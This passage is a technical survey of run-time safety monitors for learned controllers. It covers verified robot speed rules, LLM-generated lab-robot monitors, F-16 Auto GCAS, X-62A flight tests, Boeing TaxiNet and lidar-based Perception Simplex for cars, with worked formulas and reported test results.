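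The introductory example of the method is a robot that drives in a straight line towards a point it must not pass. The distance left is *d*, the top speed is *V*, and the robot makes a new decision at least every *T* seconds. It may choose any speed up to *V* if *d* ≥ *TV*, and otherwise it must stop. It can cover at most *TV* before the next decision, so it cannot pass the point if it follows this rule. The same argument applies after every decision, so the robot remains safe for any length of time. The condition *d* ≥ *TV* then becomes the monitor's rule. With a top speed of 2 metres per second and a decision every 0.1 seconds, the robot must stop once it is less than 20 centimetres away.

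This example assumes that the robot can stop instantly. The full model covers acceleration, braking and curved paths. A planner supplies a series of waypoints, each with a range of permitted speeds, and the robot must be within that range when it arrives. Suppose it is travelling at speed *v* on a straight path, and its control software, which nobody has verified, proposes an acceleration *a*. If this would leave the robot above the upper limit *v*ₕ, the monitor allows it only if

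vT + aT²/2 + [(v + aT)² − vₕ²]/(2B) + ε ≤ distance to the waypoint

The first two terms are the distance the robot covers before the next decision. The fraction is the distance it then needs to slow to *v*ₕ at its maximum braking rate *B*, and ε is a tolerance for imperfect steering. For example, suppose a robot is moving at 5 metres per second, its controller proposes speeding up by 2 metres per second every second, and the speed limit at the next waypoint is 2 metres per second. If the robot decides every 0.1 seconds, can slow by 4 metres per second every second and has a tolerance of 1 metre, the waypoint must be at least 4.4 metres away. If the waypoint is closer, the monitor rejects the proposal and applies maximum braking.

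Engineers did not have to guess this threshold, which already includes the delay between decisions. Software tools generated the monitor from the model and proved that the resulting machine code followed it. Bohrer and colleagues also proved that the robot could always reach its waypoint within the speed limits, because a robot that never moves is safe but useless. People had to intervene 868 times in the two main proofs, mostly to help the automated prover. But the proofs hold for any values of *T*, *B* and ε, so engineers can reuse them for other robots that move in roughly the same way.

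The guarantee depends on how well the model describes the real robot. The monitor therefore makes two checks: one on each proposed command, and one on whether the robot is moving as the model predicts. If the second check fails, the robot brakes, but the proof no longer guarantees the result. Bohrer and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated car with several controllers. The controller with the lowest overall error rate had these results:

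| Course | Average speed (metres per second) | Command check failed | Motion check failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight turns | 3.95 | 1.0% | 3.95% |
| Rectangle | 6.32 | 0.1% | 8.23% |
| Wide curves | 29.5 | 0.2% | 66% |

The car met the safety conditions on every course. But on the wide curves, at over 100 km/h, the simulated physics departed from the model so often that the proof covered only about a third of the driving. Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the guarantees apply most of the time, but this is true only of the two slower courses.

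The model also leaves out obstacles. Bohrer and colleagues proved that the robot follows its path within the tolerance and arrives at permitted speeds, but they left it to the planner to choose a path that avoids people. If a learned planner put a waypoint on the far side of a pedestrian, the monitor would allow the robot to drive there. They omitted obstacles because proofs of collision avoidance need restrictive assumptions about how many obstacles there are and how they move. The guarantees also assume perfect sensing, although engineers can increase ε to allow for limited sensor errors. The proof therefore covers the arithmetic and the code, but not where people are or whether the robot is heading for them.

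### Generating rules from written instructions

Many workplaces already have safety rules, but they are written for people to read. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn such rules into monitors for laboratory robots. They started with 203 rules from sources such as safety manuals and chemical hazard statements. They then added paraphrases to reach 812 examples, and five people reviewed each one.

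Given a rule that forbids mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite (the active ingredient of bleach), the language model fills in a form. The form lists the two substances, the actions the rule covers (pouring, transferring and mixing), the condition to check (the destination must not already contain an incompatible substance) and the response (block the action). A conventional program rejects forms with missing or invalid entries and turns the rest into monitors. The language model finishes before the robot starts moving, and ordinary code checks the robot's actions at run time. However, the program can't detect a valid form whose meaning differs from the original sentence.

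Such errors were common. When the rules came from a kind of source not seen in training, the model reproduced the exact condition only 23.1% of the time. This somewhat understates its accuracy, because the scoring could reject an equivalent condition written differently. The model was better at recognising which actions a rule applied to, scoring 79.4 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly included actions.

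In simulation, the unsafe-event rate was 23.8% with monitors from the complete system and 39.5% with monitors from the same language model before Yang and colleagues trained it for the task. A simple program that searched the sentences for fixed text patterns did better than the untrained model, at 34.2%.

A separate test with 70 unsafe situations helps explain the failures. Monitors from the trained model caught 41 of them, while monitors from forms that people had filled in correctly caught 54. Translation errors therefore account for 13 misses. The other 16 needed a kind of check that the system did not have, such as tracking a reaction that produces heat. The monitors from the trained model also raised false alarms in 7 of 30 safe situations.

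The simulator also gave the monitor the contents, volume and temperature of every container, which might not be available in a real laboratory. A real robot would need sensors or reliable records to determine whether a flask already held bleach. Kane and colleagues faced the same limitation on the car's network.

Other researchers are trying to translate sentences directly into timed formulas. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), for example, proposes a system that uses a feedback loop to produce formulas in signal temporal logic, a relative of the logic Kane used. Such a system would have to choose between the two translations of the following-distance rule. Both are valid formulas, so someone who knows how cars follow one another still has to notice that the first forbids harmless driving.

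## Aircraft: automatic recovery in the F-16 and a neural network that steers on the runway

Unlike a ground vehicle or a laboratory robot, an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Its monitor has to hand control to a backup while there is still enough height and time for the backup to fly the aircraft to safety.

### Switching while the backup can still recover

The standard arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed. An unverified controller flies the aircraft most of the time. Engineers add a simpler backup controller that they can verify by conventional means, and a switch that passes control to the backup before the aircraft reaches a state the backup could not recover from. Aviation engineers call Simplex and similar designs run-time assurance.

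Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the unverified controller can be a neural network, a complicated conventional program or a human pilot, because the safety mechanism does not depend on how the controller works. Verifying the mechanism therefore gets no harder as the controller grows more complex. But Hobbs and colleagues do not regard run-time assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the controller.

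The switch must enforce a stricter condition than the safety invariant. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, so it still satisfies the invariant, but no brakes could prevent the crash. The switch must therefore keep the car within the smaller set of states from which the backup can satisfy the invariant indefinitely.

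For an aircraft above flat ground, a simple version of this set depends on the height *h*, the descent rate *v* and the upward acceleration *a* that the backup can produce. If the backup needs *τ* seconds before it starts to pull up, the aircraft first loses *vτ* of height, then another *v*²/(2*a*) while the descent slows to zero. The backup can recover only if

h ≥ vτ + v²/(2a)

Suppose the backup pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. One g balances the aircraft's weight, leaving about 4 g, or 40 metres per second every second, to stop the descent. If the backup also needs one second to roll the aircraft upright, the heights are as follows.

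| Descent rate (metres per second) | Height lost while rolling | Height lost while pulling up | Height needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 m | 31 m | 81 m |
| 100 | 100 m | 125 m | 225 m |
| 200 | 200 m | 500 m | 700 m |

An aircraft descending at 100 metres per second through 200 metres is still two seconds from the ground, but this backup can no longer save it.

The switch also has to allow for what the unverified controller might do before the next check. Suppose the switch checks ten times a second and the controller could increase the descent rate by 20 metres per second every second. A descent rate of 100 metres per second could then reach 102 by the next check, so the switch should act at about 242 metres instead of 225. If the switch always allows for this, and the model of the aircraft is right, the aircraft cannot hit the ground whatever the controller commands. Bohrer and colleagues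 used the same step-by-step argument for a robot approaching a waypoint.

With a weak backup, the switch intervenes more often. If the backup could slow the descent by only 10 metres per second every second, an aircraft descending at 100 metres per second would need 600 metres to stop descending. The switch would have to take over much earlier, and would interrupt many descents that the original controller was about to end safely.

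A real aircraft also banks, changes speed and flies over hills, so engineers can rarely write the set of recoverable states as a short formula. Instead, a computer can simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. If the simulated path stays clear of the ground and ends in a condition the aircraft can hold, such as level flight, the aircraft is still recoverable.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

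The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies this idea to a human pilot rather than to learned software. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, become disoriented or concentrate on a target for too long. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground or another obstacle accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

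The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA. The system combines the aircraft's GPS position with a digital terrain map and data on how the aircraft performs. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, a computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain profile and starts the recovery when the two touch. The prediction has to allow for the recovery manoeuvre, because a dive extended in a straight line meets the ground long before a pull-up becomes necessary. The system then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. The pilot does not have to do anything but can override the system.

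In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell into a dive. According to the aviation blog Fighter Sweep, it was pointing 55 degrees below the horizon at 10,800 feet, and Auto GCAS started the recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. If the aircraft was still diving at 55 degrees by then, it was descending at about 275 metres per second. The simple formula gives a height loss of about 1,220 metres (4,000 feet). This estimate is probably too low, because in a steep dive much of the wings' lift at first pushes the aircraft forwards instead of up. The student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder than the system did. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

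The instructor, who was flying nearby, had radioed three times for the student to recover. The student was unconscious and could not respond to the calls or to an audible warning in the cockpit.

AFRL describes the recovery as starting "at the last instant". According to Hobbs and colleagues, the general aim of run-time assurance is to keep the system safe while staying as close as possible to the original controller's command. Waiting this long is useful in a fighter because its pilots fly low and dive towards targets on purpose. If the system in the one-dimensional example acted three seconds early, it would take over at 525 metres instead of 225. It would then interrupt a pilot who was planning to pull up at 400 metres, and frequent false alarms like this would give pilots a reason to override the system.

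A recovery that starts at the last moment may fail if the map shows a ridge 50 metres too low, or if the aircraft is carrying heavy weapons and cannot pull up as quickly as the computer calculated. Engineers can add a margin for such errors, but a larger margin brings back some of the false alarms that waiting avoids.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli business said it had saved at least that many when announcing in December 2026 that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, but it is undated, and its lower figures may just be older.

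These saves are much stronger evidence than a successful test, because each began with an aircraft heading for the ground in ordinary service. The saves alone do not show what share of such crashes the system prevents, because that would also require a count of the crashes it failed to prevent. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of such accidents, but does not explain how it reached that figure.

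Some of this success should carry over to a learned pilot. The ground does not move, a map shows where it is, and the same manoeuvre avoids it whether the pilot is unconscious or a neural network has made a mistake. However, a learned pilot might fly towards the ground by accident more often than a human, who rarely does, so the monitor's own failures would matter more. A conscious human can also override a recovery triggered by a map error, but a learned pilot might not recognise the error.

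### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The US Air Force Test Pilot School tests machine-learned pilots on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16. AI agents flew it on 12 test flights in December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. In 2023, agents flew it in mock dogfights against human-piloted F-16s. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

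The aircraft's protection against bad commands dates from the late 1990s. According to the aviation news service The Air Current, a system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The school left the trips unchanged when it installed machine learning. Its chief test pilot, Bill Gray, described the moments after a trip as disconcerting, because the situation seems to keep getting worse before it slowly improves.

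An official on one of the two AI programmes told AFRL that the trips allowed engineers to change an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours, without raising airworthiness issues. Kohler counts more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Wagner and colleagues hoped for this saving when they relied on a monitor alone for safety, although here a trained pilot can also take over.

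The safety pilots never had to switch off an agent during the dogfights. The Air Force accounts omit how often the automatic trips switched one off, so it is impossible to estimate how dangerous the agents' flying was or how many trips were false alarms.

A trip also ends the manoeuvre. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method, which mixes the pilot's command with the backup's. A computer repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre and finds the smallest margin *m* that the aircraft would have during it. The backup's share of control is

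λ = e^(−βm)

where β determines how quickly the backup's share grows, and λ is 1 if there is no margin left. The aircraft receives (1 − λ) times the pilot's command plus λ times the backup's. If *m* were a height in metres and β were 0.01, the backup would have 5% of the control with 300 metres to spare, 37% with 100 metres and all of it with none.

In September 2024, the team flew this system on the X-62A and completed all 14 planned tests. A human pilot flew the aircraft and was told to try to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and out of a forbidden area, even when the pilot steered hard towards it.

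The system kept slightly less well to a limit of 4 g, which the aircraft exceeded by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues had used a simple model of how the aircraft responds to a command, and the real response was more complicated. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept trying to descend below the altitude floor, and the system began intervening earlier than necessary. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which none of the rules covered. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and its angle to the oncoming air.

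The tests also combined several limits, each of which could have had its own recovery manoeuvre. Goodloe warns in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* that such manoeuvres could interfere with one another when several monitors act at once. For example, a monitor that pulls up to avoid the ground might steer the aircraft into another one overhead. Singletary and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the smallest margin across all the limits and using a single backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, which leads away from a forbidden area without approaching the floor or ceiling.

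Less published evidence covers flights with a learned pilot in control. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation in which a neural network flew an X-62A towards another aircraft and run-time assurance had to provide the evasive manoeuvre. In April 2026, the Test Pilot School put an outside developer's agent on the real aircraft and tested improved rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026) gives no results for the rules. In a separate programme that month, an AI agent used live infrared data to carry out 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026).

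### A neural network on the runway

Boeing's TaxiNet is a neural network that helps an aircraft steer along a runway. It uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centreline. Conventional software uses these estimates to steer. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network for the same task that has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters.

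According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Researchers at Berkeley tested this in a flight simulator by varying conditions such as starting position, heading and time of day, and letting the network steer for 30 seconds each time. Such tests can find conditions in which the network steers badly but cannot rule out others.

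The aerospace company Collins Aerospace built a run-time assurance system for this task. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, lists four places where a monitor can look for trouble:

- The network's inputs, such as images taken in light in which the network is known to perform poorly.
- Its internal state, such as patterns of neuron activity that have accompanied earlier mistakes.
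- Its outputs, such as an estimate that is out of bounds or inconsistent with others.
- The aircraft itself, such as its position on the runway.

Like the APD's speed rule, monitoring the aircraft has the advantage that engineers do not need to know how the network might fail. However, the monitor detects a mistake only after the mistake has begun to move the aircraft.

In the Collins demonstration, three conventional monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. The preferred monitor adds up the sideways movement measured by GPS. The second finds the painted line in the camera image with ordinary edge and pattern detection, and its estimate can correct the GPS monitor's position. The third uses inertial sensors, which measure acceleration, and the system relies on it only when the other two are unavailable, because its errors grow quickly. If the sensors read 0.02 m/s² too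 high, the position will be wrong by 1 metre after 10 seconds and by 9 metres after 30.

A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence at each moment, and a contingency manager commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT depending on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked. The engineers used software tools to generate the selector and the manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that both are correct.

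*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) considers a similar aircraft taxiing at 25 knots (about 13 metres per second) on a wet runway at dusk, where the main danger is running off the side of the runway. If the brakes could slow the aircraft by 2 metres per second every second, it would need about 41 metres to stop. If it were heading 5 degrees off the centreline, it would drift another 3.6 metres sideways while stopping. At half the speed, it would stop in about 10 metres and drift 0.9 metres.

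Slowing down therefore gives the system more room before it has to stop the aircraft, and gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to become more certain. The engineers wanted to avoid unnecessary stops because a stopped aircraft blocks the runway. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data. The system uses this check to decide whether the aircraft may resume normal taxiing after a SLOW or HALT command.

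To test the system, the engineers deliberately trained networks badly. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe in both cases, but gives no figures for interventions, unnecessary stops or distance from the edge. The demonstration therefore shows that the system can contain a serious and unfamiliar fault in the network, but not how often it would miss one.

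Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for a runway, because GPS doesn't have to recognise anything, and the monitor only has to keep the aircraft away from the edges, which is easier than following the line to within 1.5 metres. If the monitor were as accurate as the network, there would be little reason to use the network.

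The same programme later worked on collision avoidance in flight, where the system cannot command the aircraft to stop. The engineers therefore added a conventional avoidance function, which serves the same purpose as the backup in Simplex.

### Assurance levels in ASTM F3269

Aviation's usual rules offer no clear way to approve a network like TaxiNet by itself. Goodloe notes that DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, has no provisions for systems whose behaviour is unpredictable at certification. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues wrote in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) that there was no broadly accepted way to determine how often a learned component fails, and no agreed way to demonstrate its assurance. They thought a learned component without a monitor or backup might be acceptable where safety requirements were minimal, but probably not at moderate or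 higher levels.

In early 2023, EASA, the European regulator, was still developing new guidance, as were the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, which were working together. Their drafts contained objectives that, like DO-178C, focused on the development process.

ASTM F3269 is a standard for limiting the behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions, and Cofer counts a learned component as one such function. In 2020 he described a hope that the FAA would accept monitors built to the standard as sufficient protection, so that manufacturers could keep improving the complex function without having the whole aircraft certified again.

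In this design, engineers have to assure the monitor, the switch and the backup to a higher level than the complex function. Fenn and colleagues work out what this means under current aviation rules if a failure could be catastrophic, which calls for level A:

| Part | Lowest assurance level |
|---|---|
| Monitor | A |
| Switch | A |
| Backup | A |
| Learned function | C |

This saves less than the D + QM split in ISO 26262, because level C is still demanding. Developers have to trace code to requirements and measure statement coverage, which reveals little about a neural network. The monitor therefore only reduces the problem of assuring the network.

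Fenn and colleagues add two conditions. The monitor must correctly detect every failure of the learned function under all operating conditions, and no failure of the learned function may disable the monitor. ISO 26262 also requires the monitor to be independent in this way. Engineers can probably achieve this with the aircraft operating systems that Goodloe describes, which run programs in separate partitions.

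It is much less clear that a monitor can detect every failure. If the runway markings are covered and GPS is unavailable, the Collins system has only its inertial sensors, whose errors grow every second. It can stop the aircraft when its position estimate becomes too uncertain, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it would need a backup that worked without a reliable position.

Engineers can also claim the reduction from level A to level C only once. If the designers of the whole aircraft have already used a separate safeguard to justify a lower level for the steering system, that system's engineers cannot use their monitor to lower the network's level again.

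### Shared processing

Fenn and colleagues, who include Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center, point out that part of the saving may disappear when engineers decide where the learned function begins and ends. Conventional code usually resizes the camera image and adjusts its brightness before the neural network processes it, then checks the network's output. The monitor often needs similar operations, so engineers may be tempted to write that code once and use it for both.

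Suppose a mistake in the code that prepares the runway camera's images shifts every image sideways by the equivalent of 3 metres. If the network and the camera-based monitor share this code, both will place the aircraft on the centreline when it is 3 metres away. The monitor will detect no disagreement, however carefully engineers have verified the rest of it.

If the engineers treat the shared code as part of the learned function, they develop it only to level C, and a level A monitor then depends on level C code. They could develop the whole learned function to level A, but this would include the network and defeat the purpose of the monitor. Or they could treat only the network as the learned function and develop the shared code to level A. This is possible because the code is conventional, but it means more expensive software.

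The same applies to code that handles the network's output. If the safety argument relies on a program to reject any estimate that would place the aircraft off the runway, that program performs part of the monitor's function and needs the same level of assurance as the monitor.

Fenn and colleagues suggest putting the operations that need high assurance into a separate function and leaving routine ones, such as scaling the numbers for the network, at the lower assurance level. A monitor with its own sensors shares less of this processing with the network. The GPS monitor used on the runway does not need the camera, but Collins's design lets the camera-based monitor correct the GPS monitor's position. A mistake in shared image processing could therefore reach the GPS monitor too, unless something else checks the correction.

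### Monitors that are learned themselves

A monitor on the network's inputs has another weakness, because many programs that detect unfamiliar images are themselves neural networks, which developers would have to assure to level A. A conventional monitor would need a complete description of the conditions in which the network works, and Fenn and colleagues doubt that anyone can write such a description for a camera-based function. The network can also make unanticipated mistakes on images that look familiar.

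Fenn and colleagues still consider the evidence for run-time assurance in aviation compelling, and cite work on ground-collision avoidance. An F-16 can compare its GPS position with a stored map, but no map shows pedestrians and other cars. Researchers who have extended Simplex to perception therefore need a monitor that can detect obstacles independently.

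## A car monitor that must see obstacles for itself

A monitor can check a speed limit with a wheel sensor, but to enforce the rule "do not hit anything" it has to know where the obstacles are. That requires perception, the part of a driverless car that developers most often build by machine learning.

### Guards with and without machine learning

Bloomfield and Rushby divide an autonomous machine's model of the world into two parts. The local model records what is currently around the machine, such as the road layout, other vehicles and people. The domain model describes how these things behave, for example how far a car travels while it brakes. Engineers can write a domain model by hand and verify it. A conventional program can then use it to check each planned action, provided the local model is right.

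They classify systems by whether the guard (their word for a monitor) needs machine learning. In an "assuredly guarded" system, it does not. For example, a drone flown by learned software may be safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace, or geofence. Ordinary navigation and guidance systems can measure the drone's position and take over at the boundary. In an "unassuredly guarded" system, the guard itself depends on machine learning, usually for perception. A self-driving car is in this class if its guard checks each manoeuvre against a list of road users produced by a neural network.

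Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task. A driverless shuttle bus has to detect pedestrians on a shared road, but it does not need sophisticated learned perception on a dedicated, isolated track.

A guard that checks a car's actions against a wrong local model cannot show that they are safe on the real road. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and its neural network has missed a pedestrian ahead. A fully verified guard correctly calculates that the car needs 7 metres to stop, finds nothing in the local model within that distance, and lets the car continue. It does the same at every check until the car hits the pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a proposed safety function for keeping a car out of dangerous situations, because it relies on the same local model as the driving software. Such a guard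 can still catch a bad decision about a pedestrian the network has found.

The alternative is a guard with its own simple, conventional perception, such as a collision detector connected to the emergency brake. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this is enough for a car. Forward collisions are only one kind of hazard, and one study sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories. The driving software also has to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger the brake. They also give the opposing argument that crashes have many causes but only a few possible last-second responses, mainly braking and swerving. A guard might therefore need to detect little more than whether something is in the way.

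### A lidar detector that engineers can analyse

Bansal, Kim and colleagues designed a guard of this kind in *Perception Simplex* (2022). The team included Lui Sha, who developed the original Simplex architecture. They examined four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control for which investigation reports were public. In each, the automation had failed to detect an obstacle or had disregarded it, so they concentrated on this fault. Their design leaves the learned driving software in place and adds a safety layer that finds obstacles by conventional geometry and can apply the brakes.

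The safety layer looks for obstacles of any kind, as Salay and Czarnecki suggested, and does not classify them. The detector therefore has to supply only each obstacle's distance, within a known error, and the line on the road that the car must not cross.

The detector is an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering, which the same team analysed in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022). A typical lidar has a rotating vertical stack of lasers, so it measures a column of points in each direction. The algorithm works up each column and calculates the slope between consecutive points. On a flat road the slope is zero. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

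This check cannot miss a vertical surface that two neighbouring beams hit. The slope is zero on the road, some angle *α* between the last point on the road and the first point on the obstacle, and 90 degrees between the two points on the obstacle. The two changes in slope add up to 90 degrees, so at least one must be 45 degrees or more, far above the 10-degree threshold. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the check detects it only if *α* itself exceeds 10 degrees.

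Whether enough beams hit the obstacle depends on its height and distance. The beams spread out as they travel, so a low object far away can fit between two of them. The simulated lidar in *Perception Simplex* has 32 beams across about 41 degrees. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are half a metre apart at a distance of 21 metres. Bansal and colleagues summarise the result as a straight line. The algorithm always detects an obstacle at distance *x* if its height *y* satisfies

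y ≥ kx + b

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. The exact limit rises and falls as the obstacle moves from one beam to the next, and the line lies on or above it everywhere, which makes it slightly pessimistic.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- Every beam that meets a solid object within range must produce a return strong enough to record. Fog, rain, smoke and dust can violate this condition, as can very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
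- The obstacle must be wide enough for the beams to hit it. At 21 metres, the simulated lidar needs a width of about 37 centimetres. A finer one on Waymo's cars needs about 5.
- At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle. The lowest beam of the simulated lidar reaches the ground 3.9 metres away, so closer obstacles need another sensor.
- The obstacle's surface must be steeper than the 10-degree threshold, or the algorithm will treat it as road.

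Bansal and colleagues also ran the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision and were not too close for the lidar. An automatic comparison found 7,402 of them detected and 163 possibly missed. The researchers inspected the 163 by hand and decided that none was a real miss. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or in the wrong place, and in the other 10 the algorithm had split one vehicle into two. Many of the 7,565 were probably the same objects in successive frames, so this is weaker evidence than 7,565 separate obstacles would be, and the case for the detector depends more on the geometry.

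The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. The safety layer also depends on the algorithm's next steps, which group the points and filter out noise. If the filter discarded a real obstacle, the guarantee would no longer hold. Bansal and colleagues leave the analysis of these steps to future work.

Other designs use the same principle. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a monitor and backup controller that use lidar alone, while only the learned controller uses the camera. Its software reduces the lidar scan to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the detection guarantee to air taxis, with a simpler and more pessimistic rule that requires two consecutive lidar points to land on the obstacle.

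### From detection range to a speed limit

If the monitor always detects an obstacle at a certain distance, the car is safe at any speed from which it can stop within that distance. Let *D* be the detection distance minus a safety margin, *a* the braking rate and *L* the delay before the brakes act. At the maximum safe speed *v*, the stopping distance, which is *vL* + *v*²/(2*a*) as for the Autonomous Platform Demonstrator, equals *D*. Solving for *v* gives

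v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

In the published example, the obstacle is the back of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high. The car can slow by 7.5 metres per second every second, the delay is 0.01 seconds and the safety margin is 0.1 metres. These values limit the car to 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 km/h. These figures imply that the car travels 0.18 metres during the delay and 20.91 metres while braking. With the margin added, the monitor must be certain to detect the obstacle at about 21.2 metres.

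The table below uses the formula to show how much the limit depends on the assumptions. The first row is the published result, and the other rows change one or two inputs.

| Situation | Certain detection distance | Maximum safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Published example | 21.2 m | 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) |
| Delay of 0.048 s | 21.2 m | 17.4 m/s (63 km/h) |
| Delay of 0.548 s | 21.2 m | 14.1 m/s (51 km/h) |
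| Half the grip | 21.2 m | 12.5 m/s (45 km/h) |
| Finer lidar, obstacle detected at 75 m | 75 m | 33.4 m/s (120 km/h) |

The second row uses the longest processing time that Bansal and colleagues measured in the safety layer. It is almost five times the delay in their example, but the difference hardly matters. Waiting for the lidar matters more, because a sensor that scans twice a second can add half a second of delay, as in the third row. The last row is based on the 64-beam lidar in the Waymo data. According to the geometric analysis, this lidar detects anything taller than half a metre out to its full range of 75 metres, if the other conditions hold. The low limit in the published example is therefore partly due to the coarse simulated sensor.

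Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a simulator with Apollo 5.0, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The car started at 5 to 40 metres per second, 10 to 100 metres behind a stationary vehicle, which the researchers deleted from the learned detector's output. At starting speeds below the limit, the outcomes matched those of an ideal car that braked fully from the first moment. Even the ideal car crashes in some cases, since it needs 15 metres to stop from 15 metres per second. Above the limit, the monitored car crashed more often than the ideal one. The fastest speed tested below the limit was 15 metres per second, so the simulation did not check the limit closely.

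### What the guarantee leaves out

Bansal and colleagues expect a regulator to set a minimum height below which the car may ignore an obstacle. At 0.75 metres, the guarantee would cover most people standing up but not someone lying in the road. A lower minimum would cover that person, but the monitor would be certain to detect them only at a shorter distance, so the car would have to drive more slowly.

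The monitor compares the obstacles it finds with those from the learned detector and brakes only if the detector has missed one that the car might hit. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. If the learned software misses the deer, the monitor brakes. Once the learned software detects it, the monitor releases the brakes, even if the car will then hit the deer, because avoiding it might cause a worse crash with another vehicle and the monitor cannot assess that risk. The guarantee therefore covers missed obstacles but not bad decisions about obstacles the software has detected.

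This restriction makes the monitor's inability to classify objects less of a problem. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, object that a simple laser signal cannot distinguish a pedestrian, for whom a car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it may only need to slow slightly. A car that stopped for every object would be hard to use. *Perception Simplex* avoids many such stops because it ignores objects the learned detector has already reported. But the monitor may still brake hard for a harmless plastic bag that the detector does not report.

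The monitor can only brake, so it cannot steer around the obstacle. After an emergency stop, the car cannot continue its journey until the fault clears. The monitor can also trigger a stop for an object that is merely close to the car's path, because it has no information about where the lanes are.

### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a way to reduce these unnecessary stops. The monitor sends the learned software details of what is wrong with a proposed action, and uses the learned software's estimate of where the lanes are. Monitor designers normally rule out using the learned software's output in this way, because it is unverified and could make the monitor wrong.

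The system chooses each action in four steps:

1. The learned software proposes an action, and the monitor checks it against the safety constraints. If the action passes, the car carries it out.
2. If it fails, the monitor sends the constraints to the learned software, for example the position of an obstacle it has missed.
3. The learned software proposes a new action, and the monitor checks that too. If it passes, the car carries it out.
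4. If the new action also fails, the monitor applies its own safe action, which is braking.

The first safety theorem shows that, under three assumptions, every action the system chooses satisfies the constraints. The check must be sound, meaning that it never passes an unsafe action. The car must start in a state from which the monitor has a safe action, and that action must always lead to another such state. The monitor must also operate within its stated conditions, which include those for the lidar detector. The proof is simple because the first two possible actions have passed the check and the third is assumed safe.

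The theorem sets no time limit for the second proposal. In the earlier tests with Apollo, one stage of the learned detector alone took up to 0.13 seconds, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels about 2 metres. Engineers would have to include this time in the delay *L*, which would lower the maximum safe speed.

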